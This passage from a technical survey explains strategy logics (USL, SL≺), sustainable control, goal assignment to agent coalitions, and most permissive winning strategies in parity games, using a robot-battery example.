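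The choices of player $a$ at state $s$ form a nonempty family $Ch(a,s)$ of sets of states. Any choice of one player must overlap with any choice of another. A strategy $\sigma$ picks one choice $\sigma(a,h)\in Ch(a,last(h))$ for every player $a$ and history $h$. Since a strategy covers all players, a formula can bind a whole coalition to one variable.

The strategy picks only one choice at a time, but the choice can be vague. A player who chooses $\{s_0,s_1\}$ rules out every other state but does not decide between these two. In the 2013 logic, vague choices replace permitted sets of actions.

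### Adding and removing bindings

Formulas are true or false relative to a context with two parts. An assignment gives each variable its strategy, and a commitment $\kappa$ lists the current bindings in the order in which the formula introduced them. Let $C_{B,x}(h)$ be the set of next states that the players in $B$ jointly allow after $h$ when they follow $x$, that is, the intersection of their choices. The context as a whole allows the set $N_\kappa(h)$. With no bindings this is the set of all states, and each further binding changes it as follows:

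$$N_{\kappa\cdot(B,x)}(h)=\begin{cases}N_\kappa(h)\cap C_{B,x}(h) & \text{if this intersection is nonempty,}\\ N_\kappa(h) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The outcomes are the plays in which every next state belongs to the allowed set. The two operators are then

- $(B\triangleright x)\psi$, the binder, which is true if $\psi$ is true on every outcome after $(B,x)$ joins the end of the list;
- $(B\not\triangleright x)\psi$, the unbinder, which is true if $\psi$ is true on every outcome after the players in $B$ stop following $x$.

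A commitment has to record the order of a player's strategies because the order can change the result. Suppose a player follows four strategies that, after some history, prescribe the choices {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {1} and {3}, in that order. The first two leave {2, 3}. The choice {1} has no state in common with this set, so it has no effect, and {3} then narrows the set to {3}. If {1} had come second, it would have reduced the set to {1}, and neither of the later choices would have had any effect.

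Two strategies are coherent if their choices overlap for every player after every history. If they conflict after some histories, the earlier binding takes precedence after those histories only. The later binding stays on the list, so it takes effect if the unbinder removes the one that blocked it.

#### Why the earlier binding prevails

In the battery game, the robot's choices at High are {High} for rest and {Low} for work. The formula

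$$\exists x\,(robot\triangleright x)\big(X\,high\,\wedge\,\exists y\,(robot\triangleright y)\,X\,low\big)$$

requires the robot to ensure that the next state is High and, while keeping to that strategy, to ensure that it is Low. This is impossible, and the formula is false. To satisfy $X\,high$, the robot must rest under $x$. If $y$ prescribes work, it conflicts with $x$ and has no effect, so the next state is still High.

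Under the opposite rule, $y$ would override $x$, revoking the earlier binding without an unbinder. The next state would then be Low, and the formula would be true. When the earlier binding stays in force, each new binding can only remove outcomes, so whatever was true of all outcomes is still true of those that remain.

When one player's choices overlap, the rule can intersect them into a set that is not one of that player's choices and that excludes moves that are up to someone else. At Low, the weather's choices are {High, Low} for mild and {High, Flat} for harsh. By the definition these are coherent, and together they allow only High. The formula $\exists x\,(weather\triangleright x)\,\exists y\,(weather\triangleright y)\,X\,high$ is therefore true at Low. But the weather cannot make the robot rest in the game, because it is either mild or harsh and the robot can work in both.

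### One-shot and sustainable capability

"The player can always achieve $p$" has two meanings, and USL has a formula for each:

$$\text{one-shot:}\quad \exists x\,(a\triangleright x)\,G\,\exists y\,(a\not\triangleright x)(a\triangleright y)\,X\,p$$

$$\text{sustainable:}\quad \exists x\,(a\triangleright x)\,G\,\exists y\,(a\triangleright y)\,X\,p$$

The formulas for one-shot and sustainable capabilities differ only in the unbinder. A player can use either kind of capability at any time, but may be able to use a one-shot capability only once, whereas a sustainable capability remains available after use.

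Chareton and colleagues compare two structures with a single player. In essence they are as follows.

| Structure | State | $p$ | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | $s_0$ | false | $\{s_0\}$, $\{s_1\}$ |
| $M_1$ | $s_1$ | true | $\{s_2\}$ |
| $M_1$ | $s_2$ | false | $\{s_2\}$ |
| $M_2$ | $s_0$ | false | $\{s_0,s_1\}$, $\{s_1\}$ |
| $M_2$ | $s_1$ | true | $\{s_0,s_1\}$, $\{s_1\}$ |

In $M_1$ the one-shot formula is true at $s_0$. The player stays there forever under $x$ but can at any moment drop $x$ and move to $s_1$, where $p$ is true. Play then goes to $s_2$ and $p is never true again, so the player can use this capability only once.

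The sustainable formula is false in $M_1$ because every choice in $M_1$ contains one state, so $x$ fixes the whole play and no later binding can change it. The formula would then require $p$ to be true at every state after the first, but no play from $s_0$ visits $s_1$ more than once.

The sustainable formula is true in $M_2$. Let $x$ be the strategy that always chooses $\{s_0,s_1\}$. At any moment the player can add a strategy that chooses $\{s_1\}$ now and $\{s_0,s_1\}$ from then on. This strategy is coherent with $x$, and together they lead to $s_1$. The outcomes of $x$ include all those in which the player has already done this any number of times, and $G$ requires the player to have the capability at every position of those outcomes too.

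The battery game resembles $M_1$. At High, the robot has a one-shot capability to reach Low next, which it keeps only while it rests. It does not have a sustainable capability to do so. The one-shot formula corresponds to the ATL reading of the earlier nested formula, and the sustainable formula corresponds to its reading with irrevocable strategies. USL can express both.

### Sustainable control

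A sustainable capability can be trivial. If $p$ is true in every state, the sustainable formula is true although the player has nothing to decide. Chareton and colleagues therefore define sustainable control, which requires the player to be able to make $p$ true next, to be able to make it false next, and to remain able to do both:

$$\exists x\,(a\triangleright x)\,G\,\big(\exists y\,(a\triangleright y)\,X\,p\,\wedge\,\exists z\,(a\triangleright z)\,X\,\neg p\big).$$

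This formula is false in $M_2$ as given above, because no choice forces $s_0$. It becomes true if the choice $\{s_0\}$ is added at both states. The strategy $x$ again chooses $\{s_0,s_1\}$ every time, and the player can narrow it to either state.

#### Deterministic models

Chareton and colleagues call a model deterministic if one choice from each player always determines the next state. They argue that sustainable control fails in every such model. With one player, each choice contains a single state, so $x$ already determines whether $p$ is true next. A further binding either agrees with $x$ or conflicts with it and has no effect, so one of the two conjuncts must be false.

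With several players, the claim doesn't follow from the definitions, for the same reason that the weather seemed able to force High. Suppose that in every state one player can choose {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {2, 4}, and the other can choose {1, 4} or {2, 3}. Any two opposing choices share exactly one state, so the model is deterministic. Let $p$ be true only at state 1. If the first player's strategy is always to choose {1, 2}, adding {1, 3} to it leaves only state 1, and adding {2, 4} leaves only state 2. The formula for sustainable control is therefore true, even though the second player decides between 1 and 2. The claim holds if no two choices of the same player overlap, as with the robot.

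#### Why Strategy Logic cannot express it

Vague choices alone are not enough to express sustainable control in Strategy Logic. Chareton and colleagues extend Strategy Logic's semantics to their models by requiring temporal formulas to be true on all outcomes, then sketch a proof that no Strategy Logic formula is equivalent to the formula for sustainable control. A new binding in Strategy Logic replaces the old one, so a formula has to introduce the player's freedom again each time the player uses it.

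The proof uses an infinite sequence of formulas $\Gamma_0,\Gamma_1,\Gamma_2,\dots$ $\Gamma_0$ means that the player can always choose whether $p$ is true next. $\Gamma_1$ adds that the player still has this ability after either choice, $\Gamma_2$ adds the same for a further choice, and so on. Sustainable control holds exactly when all of these formulas hold.

Suppose a single formula $\varphi$ of Strategy Logic is equivalent to the whole series. In the first case, $\varphi$ only asserts that strategies exist. On a binary tree, a strategy amounts to a set of nodes, for instance those where the player goes left, so $\varphi$ asserts only that certain sets of nodes exist. A compactness argument shows that no formula of this kind is equivalent to the whole series.

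In the remaining case, $\varphi$ also quantifies universally over the player's strategies. But $\varphi$ must be true in structures where the player can produce any pattern of $p$ and $\neg p$. In these structures, a condition on the result of every strategy must hold for every pattern, so it excludes none of them. Removing such conditions gives an equivalent formula that has only existential quantifiers over the player's strategies, which contradicts the first case. The result also holds for ATL with strategy contexts, which is less expressive than Strategy Logic.

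An operator that deletes strategies adds no expressive power by itself. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, add an unbinder and the path quantifier E to Strategy Logic, but let each player hold only one strategy at a time. They translate every formula of the larger logic into Strategy Logic. The translation tracks which players are unbound, and where the formula has E, it chooses strategies for exactly those players. The formulas grow only linearly, and model checking is no harder. USL's distinguishing feature is its binder, which lets strategies accumulate.

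USL can express every Strategy Logic formula. It reproduces a Strategy Logic binding by first unbinding the player from every variable and then binding the player to the new variable.

### Multi-strategies in the journal version

In *A Logic with Revocable and Refinable Strategies*, Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil (2015) base USL on multi-strategies, their name for nondeterministic strategies. Their later paper in French, *Sur l'assignation de buts comportementaux à des coalitions d'agents* (2017), summarises this version, in which the models are concurrent game structures and a player who follows several multi-strategies may take only actions that all of them permit.

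This removes the problem with overlapping choices. A weather that must be mild and must also be harsh has no permitted action, so it can no longer appear to force High. The change also means that sustainable control no longer needs an undetermined next state. Take the cautious strategy, which permits both actions at High and only rest at Low, and the formula

$$\exists x\,(robot\triangleright x)\,G\,\big(\exists y\,(robot\triangleright y)\,X F\,low\,\wedge\,\exists z\,(robot\triangleright z)\,X\neg F\,low\big).$$

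The formula means that the robot can always decide whether the battery will ever be low again, whatever it has done before. This is true at High when $x$ is the cautious strategy. The robot can narrow $x$ by always working at High, which brings the battery back to Low, or by always resting there, which keeps it away from Low. Both are possible after every history that the cautious strategy allows, including those that end in Low. Under the 2013 definitions the same formula is false, because the robot's choices never overlap and it cannot narrow $x$ any further.

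The robot still has no sustainable control over whether the next state is Low, because it loses that choice once the battery is at Low.

The two versions also treat conflicts differently. In the French paper, if a player's multi-strategies have no action in common after some history, play stops there, so the temporal operators must also apply to finite executions. The formula that required High and Low at once is still false, provided that "next" requires a next state to exist. However, an execution that stops at High never reaches Flat, so a robot could satisfy the safety goal $G\,\neg flat$ by following contradictory instructions. With the same reading of "next", adding $G\,X\,true$ to the goal prevents this, because that formula is false on every finite execution. Chareton and colleagues accept finite executions because they want to describe in detail how far a player can combine the behaviour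 that different goals require. They note that one can also specify models in which every execution is infinite.

The journal version also defines equality between multi-strategies and uses it to quantify over deterministic strategies alone, as SLeRCN does with $DETER(x)$. USL can therefore express everything that Strategy Logic can, and Chareton and colleagues conclude that it is strictly more expressive. Model checking remains decidable on finite structures but is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Satisfiability is undecidable. Both results also hold for Strategy Logic.

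### Assigning goals to coalitions

Chareton and colleagues developed USL for requirements engineering, where engineers work out what a system must do before they build it. Some established methods start from goals and others from the agents that pursue them. *A Formal Treatment of Agents, Goals and Operations Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil, 2011) introduced KHI, a small modelling language that combines both approaches, and defined its meaning in a fragment of ATL*. The 2017 version uses USL instead.

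A KHI model describes agents by their capabilities. Each capability lets an agent change a system variable to a value from a finite set when a certain condition holds. Goals are temporal formulas, and an assignment makes a coalition of agents responsible for each goal. An agent can belong to several coalitions, so it may have to serve several goals at once. Let $A_g$ be the coalition responsible for goal $g$, and let $x_g$ contain one multi-strategy for each of its members. There are four criteria for a good assignment of a set $G$ of goals, two of which also involve a further goal $h$.

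| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Local correctness | $\bigwedge_{g\in G}\exists x_g\,(A_g\triangleright x_g)\,g$ |
| Global correctness, $GC(G)$ | $\exists x\,\bigwedge_{g\in G}(A_g\triangleright x_g)\,g$ |
| Collaboration of $h$ with $G$ | $\exists x_h\,(A_h\triangleright x_h)\,(h\wedge GC(G))$ |
| Contribution of $h$ to $G$ | $\exists y_h\,(A_h\triangleright y_h)\,h\;\wedge\;\forall x_h\,\big((A_h\triangleright x_h)\,h\to(A_h\triangleright x_h)\,GC(G)\big)$ |

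Local correctness requires that each coalition can achieve its own goal whatever the others do. Suppose the robot is responsible for both $G\,high$ and $F\,low$. At High it can achieve each goal separately, so the assignment is locally correct. Global correctness requires one multi-strategy per agent that works for all its coalitions. The robot has no multi-strategy that achieves both goals, so the assignment is not globally correct.

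Collaboration allows one coalition to depend on another. Suppose the weather is responsible for $h=G\,\neg flat$ and the robot for $F G\,low$, which means that the battery eventually stays low. The robot can't achieve its goal alone. But if the weather is always mild, $h$ is true and the robot can achieve its goal by always working, so the criterion is met.

The contribution criterion applies when the engineer can't tell a coalition how to achieve its goal $h$, so every strategy that achieves $h$ has to help. This is true in the example, because the weather can rule out a flat battery only by being mild whenever the battery is low. If $h$ required only that the battery not be flat after two rounds, collaboration would still be possible, but contribution would fail, since the weather could turn harsh in the third round. The first half of the formula requires $h$ to be achievable. Without it,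 an impossible goal would count as a contribution, much as Mansky and Gunter's rely-guarantee arrow is true when no refinement ensures the condition on its left.

The accumulating binder matters when the same agent serves both $h$ and a goal in $G$. Suppose the robot is responsible for $h=G\,high$ and for $F\,low$. If the second binding replaced the first, the collaboration formula would be true at High, because the robot can rest forever under one strategy and work under the other. In USL the robot must follow both strategies, so the formula is false.

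Chareton and colleagues check the criteria by building a concurrent game structure from the agents' capabilities. Its states are the possible values of the system's variables. The structure is finite, so the check is decidable. In *Evaluating the Assignment of Behavioral Goals to Coalitions of Agents* (Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil, 2015), they apply the approach to a toy example in which a provider and two clients exchange resources, and call the modelling framework Kore. KHI does not use all of USL's expressive power, and they leave open whether a smaller fragment would be enough for it and allow model checking with reasonable computing resources in practice.

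## Most permissive winning strategies in parity games

An agent that follows a nondeterministic strategy can pursue further goals only through actions the strategy permits. It would therefore help to start from a winning strategy that allows everything any other winning strategy allows. Such a most permissive strategy exists if the goal is to avoid certain states, but usually not if the goal is to reach certain states.

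### Origins in supervisory control

The idea began in supervisory control. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a plant by the strings of events it can produce. One of its examples is a machine that starts a job and then either finishes it or breaks down and is repaired. A supervisor can disable only some events. For instance, it can keep the machine from starting, but it can't stop a breakdown once the machine is working.

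Suppose $L$ is the set of acceptable strings. The supervisor needs a subset $K$ of $L$ that it can enforce, so whenever an event it can't disable may follow a string in $K$, the longer string must also be in $K$. Control theorists call such a set controllable. Any union of controllable sets is controllable, so the union of all controllable subsets of $L$ is the largest controllable subset. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, characterise this set as a greatest fixed point. They compute it for regular languages by starting with $L$ and shrinking it until nothing changes, much as the ATL algorithm does for "always".

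This argument relies on the strings being finite. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, asked what remains of it when plays are infinite and the goal can depend on what happens in the long run. (Supervisory control and the synthesis of strategies in computer science developed largely separately. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, later worked out a formal connection.)

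### Parity games

A parity game is a turn-based game for two players on a finite graph. Each vertex belongs to player 0 or player 1, and its owner chooses the next vertex from there. Each vertex also has a natural number called its priority. Player 0 wins an infinite play if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. (Some definitions use the largest.) A player loses if it is their turn and they have no move.

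Parity games can encode every regular objective, including every property of a play that the temporal formulas in the first section can express. A player who can win a parity game can do so with a memoryless strategy.

In the parity-game version of the battery game, the robot is player 0 and the weather is player 1. The weather matters only when the robot works on a low battery, so the game needs just one extra vertex, Busy, where player 1 chooses the weather. That choice can now depend on the robot's, but a winning strategy has to succeed in any weather anyway.

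| Vertex | Who chooses | Next vertex | Priority for "never Flat" | Priority for "Low again and again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | robot | High or Low | 0 | 1 |
| Low | robot | High or Busy | 0 | 0 |
| Busy | weather | Low or Flat | 0 | 2 |
| Flat | robot | Flat | 1 | 1 |

### Comparing strategies by the plays they allow

Let $Beh(v,\sigma)$ be the set of all plays from $v$, finite or infinite, that the strategy $\sigma$ allows. If $\sigma$ doesn't win from $v$, the set is empty. Bernet and colleagues count $\sigma$ as at least as permissive as $\tau$ if

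$$Beh(v,\tau)\subseteq Beh(v,\sigma)\quad\text{for every vertex } v.$$

This is behaviour inclusion, which can differ from refinement. The six strategies from the first section that permit only rest at High and permit work at Low don't win from Low. They are therefore less permissive than the cautious strategy under behaviour inclusion, but they don't refine it.

Under refinement, there isn't even a greatest strategy among those that keep the battery from going flat starting from High. Such a strategy would have to permit work at High, as the cautious strategy does, and work after the history High, Low, as the six strategies do. A robot that did both could drain the battery. Behaviour inclusion avoids this by ignoring what a strategy permits after histories it never reaches.

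### Safety games have a most permissive strategy

In a safety game, player 0 wins by keeping the play out of forbidden vertices. Forbidden vertices have priority 1 and all others have priority 0. Once the play enters a forbidden vertex, player 1 can keep it among forbidden vertices.

The shrinking computation for "always" in ATL also finds the winning region $W$ here. It starts with all vertices of priority 0 and removes those from which player 0 can't keep the play inside. The most permissive strategy then permits every move that stays in $W$:

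$$\sigma(v)=\{v'\in W : (v,v')\in E\},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges.

This strategy wins from every vertex in $W$, because player 0 always has a move that stays in $W$ and player 1 has no move that leaves it. It is also the most permissive. From any vertex outside $W$, player 1 can force the play into a forbidden vertex by retracing the removals in reverse order, so a strategy that let a play leave $W$ would allow a losing play. Every play that a winning strategy allows therefore stays in $W$, and $\sigma$ permits each of its steps.

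For "never Flat", the computation keeps High and Low and removes Busy, because the weather can move from Busy to Flat. The result is again the cautious strategy, which permits both moves at High but only the move to High at Low. So no strategy that guarantees avoiding Flat allows a play that the cautious strategy rules out.

### Other games do not

The smallest counterexample has two vertices, 1 and 2, named by their priorities and both belonging to player 0. The only move from vertex 1 is to vertex 2, and at vertex 2 player 0 can stay or move to vertex 1. Player 0 wins exactly when the play visits vertex 1 finitely many times.

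For any number $k$, the strategy that allows at most $k$ moves back to vertex 1 wins. Raising the limit from $k$ to $k+1$ gives a more permissive winning strategy. But a strategy that allowed everything these strategies allow would have no limit, so it would also allow the play to return to vertex 1 forever.

"Eventually Low" has the same problem in the battery game. From High, the robot may rest up to five times before it first works, or up to a million times, and each limit gives a winning strategy. Without a limit, the robot may rest for ever and never reach Low. (To write this goal with priorities, make a second copy of the graph for the time after the first visit to Low. Every vertex has priority 1 in the original and 0 in the copy.)

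Bernet and colleagues prove that a parity game has a most permissive winning strategy only if it is essentially a safety game, meaning that one can replace its priorities with 0 and 1 to obtain a safety game with the same most permissive strategy.

For the proof, let $W$ be player 0's winning region, let $\sigma$ be any winning strategy for player 0, and suppose that some infinite path $P$ inside $W$ is losing for player 0. For each finite prefix $u$ of $P$, let $\sigma_u$ follow $u$ and switch to $\sigma$ when $u$ ends or player 1 leaves it. The play is still in $W$ at that point, so $\sigma$ wins from there. Each $\sigma_u$ is therefore winning, because the winner depends only on the priorities that occur infinitely often, and the moves before the switch don't affect those.

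A most permissive strategy would have to allow everything that any $\sigma_u$ allows, including every finite prefix of $P$. Since a strategy permits moves one at a time, it would also allow $P$, so it would not be winning. Hence, if a most permissive strategy exists, every infinite path inside $W$ is winning for player 0. The player then only has to stay in $W$, so one can assign priority 0 to the vertices in $W$ and 1 to the rest.

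A similar argument rules out maximally permissive strategies under behaviour inclusion, meaning winning strategies that no other winning strategy strictly extends. If there is a losing path $P$ inside $W$, every winning strategy must forbid some step of it. Permitting that step and following $\sigma$ afterwards gives a winning strategy that allows strictly more. (The next section shows how to write maximal permissiveness as a formula.)

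The proof needs strategies with memory, since $\sigma_u$ depends on how far along $u$ the play is. Among memoryless strategies, the game with two vertices does have a greatest winning strategy, because the only winning one is to stay at vertex 2.

It also matters that the new priorities preserve the most permissive strategy, not just the winning region. Giving priority 0 to the vertices in the winning region and 1 to all others turns any parity game into a safety game with the same winning region. In the game with two vertices, both would get 0, so permitting every move would win, although it loses in the original game.

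### Counters that turn a parity game into a safety game

Most parity games have no most permissive strategy, so Bernet and colleagues use a weaker condition. They call a winning strategy permissive if it allows every behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy, deterministic or not. Every parity game has such a strategy, but it may need memory.

In one of their examples, player 0 can go round a loop from $a$ to $c$ to $b$ and back to $a$, go directly from $a$ to $b$, or stay at $b$. Vertex $c$ has priority 1, and the other two have priority 2. Forbidding either the move from $a$ to $c$ or the move from $b$ to $a$ is enough to win, so two memoryless winning strategies each forbid a single move. A memoryless strategy that permitted every move allowed by either of them would permit all moves, and player 0 could lose by going round the loop forever. A strategy with memory can permit the move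 from $b$ to $a$ until the play has gone from $a$ to $c$.

The general construction uses counters. For each odd priority $p$, let $n_p$ be the number of vertices with that priority, and keep a counter that runs from 0 to $n_p$. The counters change whenever the play leaves a vertex:

- If its priority $p$ is even, reset the counters of all odd priorities greater than $p$.
- If $p$ is odd, add 1 to its counter and reset the counters of all greater priorities. If the counter is already at $n_p$, carry the 1 to the next smaller odd priority, as in ordinary addition. If there is no smaller one, the counters overflow and stay that way.

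(For even priorities, the formula in the paper resets one counter too few. The proofs and the later algorithm use the rule given here.)

Suppose a game has one vertex of priority 1 and two of priority 3. Write the counter for 1 first and the counter for 3 second. If the play leaves vertices with priorities 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 in that order, the counters go through

$$00\to 01\to 02\to 00\to 01\to 02\to 10.$$

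The 2 resets the counter for 3, and the last 3 causes a carry. Leaving a vertex of priority 1 would now make the counters overflow.

The new game is played on pairs of a vertex and a counter value, and player 0 must avoid an overflow. This is a safety game, so it has a most permissive winning strategy. That strategy translates to a strategy in the original game that uses the counters as memory.

The resulting strategy wins because player 0 wins every infinite play without an overflow. If the smallest priority to occur infinitely often were an odd number $p$, then from some point on no smaller priority would reset the counter for $p$, and repeated visits to $p$ would eventually cause an overflow.

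The strategy is also permissive, because a memoryless winning strategy never causes an overflow. Suppose the counter for $p$ is about to exceed $n_p$ and no carry has happened yet. The play has then made $n_p+1$ visits to vertices of priority $p$, with no smaller priority in between. Only $n_p$ vertices have priority $p$, so the play has visited one of them twice. The smallest priority on the loop between those two visits is $p$, which is odd. A memoryless strategy that allows this loop once allows it forever, so it would lose.

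#### The counters in the battery game

For "Low again and again", two vertices, High and Flat, have priority 1, so there is one counter, which runs from 0 to 2. Leaving High or Flat adds 1 to the counter, leaving Low resets it to 0, and leaving Busy does not change it.

| Vertex | Counter | Possible next positions | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | High with 1, Low with 1 | both |
| High | 1 | High with 2, Low with 2 | only Low |
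| High | 2 | overflow | lost |
| Low | any | High with 0, Busy with 0 | only High |

The robot must avoid Busy because the weather can move from there to Flat, where the counter rises until it overflows. At High the robot may rest once, but then it must work. This is the strategy from the first section that made the robot work after any history ending in High, High.

The limit of one rest comes partly from the choice of priorities. Giving Busy priority 1 would describe the same objective, but the counter would then run to 3 and the robot could rest twice in a row. Both strategies are permissive in the sense of Bernet and colleagues, since both allow the only memoryless winning strategy from High, which is to work at High and rest at Low.

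#### Time and space

The safety game can be exponentially larger than the original, but an algorithm doesn't have to build it. If player 0 can win with some counter value, they can also win with any smaller value, so the algorithm only needs to store the largest winning value for each vertex. In the battery game this is 1 for High and 2 for Low, while Busy and Flat have none. The algorithm starts every vertex at the maximum and lowers the values until they are consistent.

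For $n$ vertices and $d$ different priorities, this takes $O(n^{d/2+1})$ time and $O(nd\log n)$ space. In 2002 these were also the best known bounds for the simpler task of finding the winning region. Jurdziński had already published the same algorithm for that task, so his algorithm also computes a permissive strategy.

Bernet and colleagues left open whether a much smaller memory would be enough. Polynomial-size memory would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games.

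### Muller games

In a Muller game, the winner depends on which vertices the play visits infinitely often. Players may need memory to win, so covering all memoryless strategies would be too weak a requirement. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) uses scores instead. The score of a set is the number of times the play has visited all of its vertices since last leaving the set. A player who can win can do so while keeping the scores of all the opponent's sets at 2 or below.

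The condition "the opponent never scores 3" defines a safety game, with at most $(n!)^3$ vertices for a Muller game with $n$ vertices. The most permissive strategy of this safety game gives a strategy for the Muller game that covers every strategy that prevents the opponent from scoring 3. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* also notes that the strategy built with counters for parity games covers more than the memoryless strategies, because it too covers every strategy that keeps certain scores low.

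### Penalties for blocked moves

Bouyer and colleagues measure a strategy's permissiveness by its penalty, with a lower penalty meaning a more permissive strategy. Every move of player 0 has a weight, which the player incurs as a penalty each time the strategy forbids that move. The penalty of a play is the long-run average penalty per step, or infinity if player 0 loses the play. The penalty of a strategy is the highest penalty of any play it allows.

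Suppose the objective is "Low again and again", play starts at High, and each blocked move carries a penalty of 1. A winning strategy must forbid work at Low, because the battery could go flat. It must also, from time to time, forbid rest at High. Suppose it permits at most $k$ consecutive visits to High and then requires work.

| $k$ | A play with the highest penalty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
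| 1 | High, Low, repeated | 1 |
| 2 | High, High, Low, repeated | 2/3 |
| 3 or more | High, Low, repeated | 1/2 |

From $k=3$ on, raising the limit no longer lowers the penalty. The robot can always choose to work at once, and then it incurs the penalty for the blocked move at Low in every second step. No other winning strategy has a penalty below 1/2. Each higher limit still gives a more permissive strategy under behaviour inclusion, so the two measures rank these strategies differently.

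In the earlier game with two vertices, all winning strategies have the same penalty if every move has weight 1. Whatever the limit on returns to vertex 1, some play reaches it, and from then on the player incurs a penalty of 1 at every step. The strategy that always stays at vertex 2 therefore has the same penalty as one that allows a million returns.

Some strategy always achieves the lowest possible penalty, but it may need infinite memory. Suppose blocking work at Low carries no penalty. With limit $k$, the highest average penalty is then $1/(k+1)$. To bring it down to 0, the robot has to raise the limit after each visit to Low, which requires infinite memory. Bouyer and colleagues give a similar example.

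#### Complexity

To compute the lowest penalty, Bouyer and colleagues let player 0 choose a set of permitted moves and player 1 then choose one move from it. Each set has a negative reward based on the moves it leaves out. In the resulting game, strategies are deterministic, and player 0 tries to satisfy the parity condition and maximise the average reward. This game is exponentially larger than the original, because a vertex with $r$ successors has $2^r-1$ nonempty sets of moves.

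Most of these sets are unnecessary. Player 1 has an optimal strategy that ranks the successors of each vertex and always picks the lowest-ranked one in the set. Against this strategy, player 0 can add every successor ranked above that one without doing worse, which leaves only $r$ sets to consider.

Bouyer and colleagues use this to show that deciding whether the lowest penalty is at most a given number is in both NP and coNP, so yes and no answers both have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. Their algorithm for computing the lowest penalties takes $O(n^{d+3}\cdot m\cdot w)$ time, where $n$ is the number of vertices, $m$ the number of edges, $d$ the number of priorities and $w$ the largest weight. The running time is polynomial if the number of priorities is bounded and every blocked move has weight 1. They left for future work how to compute finite-memory strategies that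 come close to the lowest penalty.

### Equilibria, templates and shields

Goeminne and Monmege (2024), in *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, extend penalties to games in which each player wants to reach a target. They look for one nondeterministic strategy per player such that every way of following them deterministically is a Nash equilibrium. This condition is stricter than the qualitative equilibria of Griffith and Gunter, which assign each player a single score for all outcomes together. A most permissive equilibrium may not exist, so Goeminne and Monmege limit each player's penalty, which here is the highest total along a play rather than an average. Deciding whether an equilibrium within the limits exists takes polynomial space if the limits are written in unary. The same holds for subgame perfect equilibria, which must remain equilibria after every history.

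Another approach replaces permitted sets with conditions on how often a player must take certain moves. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) uses such conditions, including live-groups, which a later section explains. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) still uses behaviour inclusion to compare the strategies it extracts from templates.

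In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a shield restricts the program to safe actions. Cano Córdoba (2025) proves in *Towards Responsible AI* that the most permissive winning strategy in a safety game gives the correct shield that interferes least, and that no such shield exists when the requirement is to take a certain action at least once.

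## SL≺ and the specification of how much freedom a strategy leaves

In 2020 De Giacomo and colleagues introduced SL≺, which adds nondeterministic strategies and a refinement operator to Strategy Logic. Griffith and Gunter had already added both in SLeRCN, which the 2020 paper does not cite. SL≺ assigns strategies to players differently from SLeRCN, and De Giacomo and colleagues use it mainly to specify which options a strategy must leave open.

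### Syntax and semantics

The grammar has formulas $\varphi$, which are true or false after a history, and formulas $\psi$, which are true or false on a play:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\vee\varphi \mid \exists x\,\varphi \mid (a,x)\varphi \mid x\preceq y \mid E\psi$$

$$\psi ::= \varphi \mid \neg\psi \mid \psi\vee\psi \mid X\psi \mid \psi\,U\,\psi$$

The quantifier $\exists x$ and the binding $(a,x)$ work as in the logic of Mogavero and colleagues, except that $x$ ranges over nondeterministic strategies. The formula $x\preceq y$, like $x\sqsubseteq y$ in SLeRCN, means that $x$ refines $y$ from the current history on, and $x\prec y$ means that $x$ refines $y$ but $y$ does not refine $x$. The formula $E\psi$ is true if some outcome of the players' current strategies satisfies $\psi$, where players without a strategy may take any action. The quantifier $\exists^d x$ means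 "there is a deterministic strategy $x$" and can be expressed using refinement, as in SLeRCN.

In SLeRCN, the formula $\psi(x,w)$ both assigns strategies to the robot and the weather and requires all outcomes to satisfy $\psi$. SL≺ separates these steps, as in $(robot,x)(weather,w)\,A\psi$, so a formula can bind only the robot to a strategy and leave the weather free. SL≺ also does not tie variables to particular players, so two players can share a strategy.

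The outcome quantifier $E$ comes from an earlier logic, Branching-time Strategy Logic. In *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020) explain that ordinary Strategy Logic evaluates temporal operators on a single play, so every player needs a deterministic strategy. If the formula specifies whether it is about some outcome or all of them, players can have nondeterministic strategies or no strategy at all. But the truth of a closed formula (one without free variables) may then depend on the strategies in force. At High, $A F\,low$ is false if the robot has no strategy and true if it follows one that always works. In SLeRCN, the truth of a closed formula depends only on the current state.

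### Outcomes as deterministic refinements

Refinement can replace the outcome quantifier. Let $B$ be the set of players who have a strategy, and let $x_a$ be the variable for the strategy of player $a$. For every formula $\psi$ of linear temporal logic (LTL), which has only temporal and Boolean operators, De Giacomo and colleagues state that $E\psi$ is equivalent to

$$\exists^d y_1\dots\exists^d y_n\,\Big(\bigwedge_{a\in B} y_a\preceq x_a\;\wedge\;(1,y_1)\dots(n,y_n)\,A\psi\Big).$$

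If every player has a deterministic strategy, there is exactly one play. Because $y_a$ refines $x_a$, that play is an outcome of the original strategies. Conversely, for any outcome there are deterministic strategies that produce it.

Suppose the robot follows the cautious strategy, which permits both actions at High and only rest at Low. Then $E G\,high$ and $E F\,low$ are both true at High, since they can use different refinements. The first is true because the robot always rests under one refinement, and the second because it works under another.

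The restriction to LTL is necessary. Under the cautious strategy, $E G\,(high\wedge E F\,low)$ is true at High, since a robot that rests forever could still work at any moment. The longer formula would bind the robot to a strategy that always rests before evaluating the inner $E F\,low$, so it would be false. De Giacomo and colleagues keep $E$ in the language because formulas without it are longer and harder to check.

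### Required possibilities

As shown earlier, nondeterministic strategies matter only if a specification requires several outcomes to be possible. De Giacomo and colleagues write the general synthesis problem as

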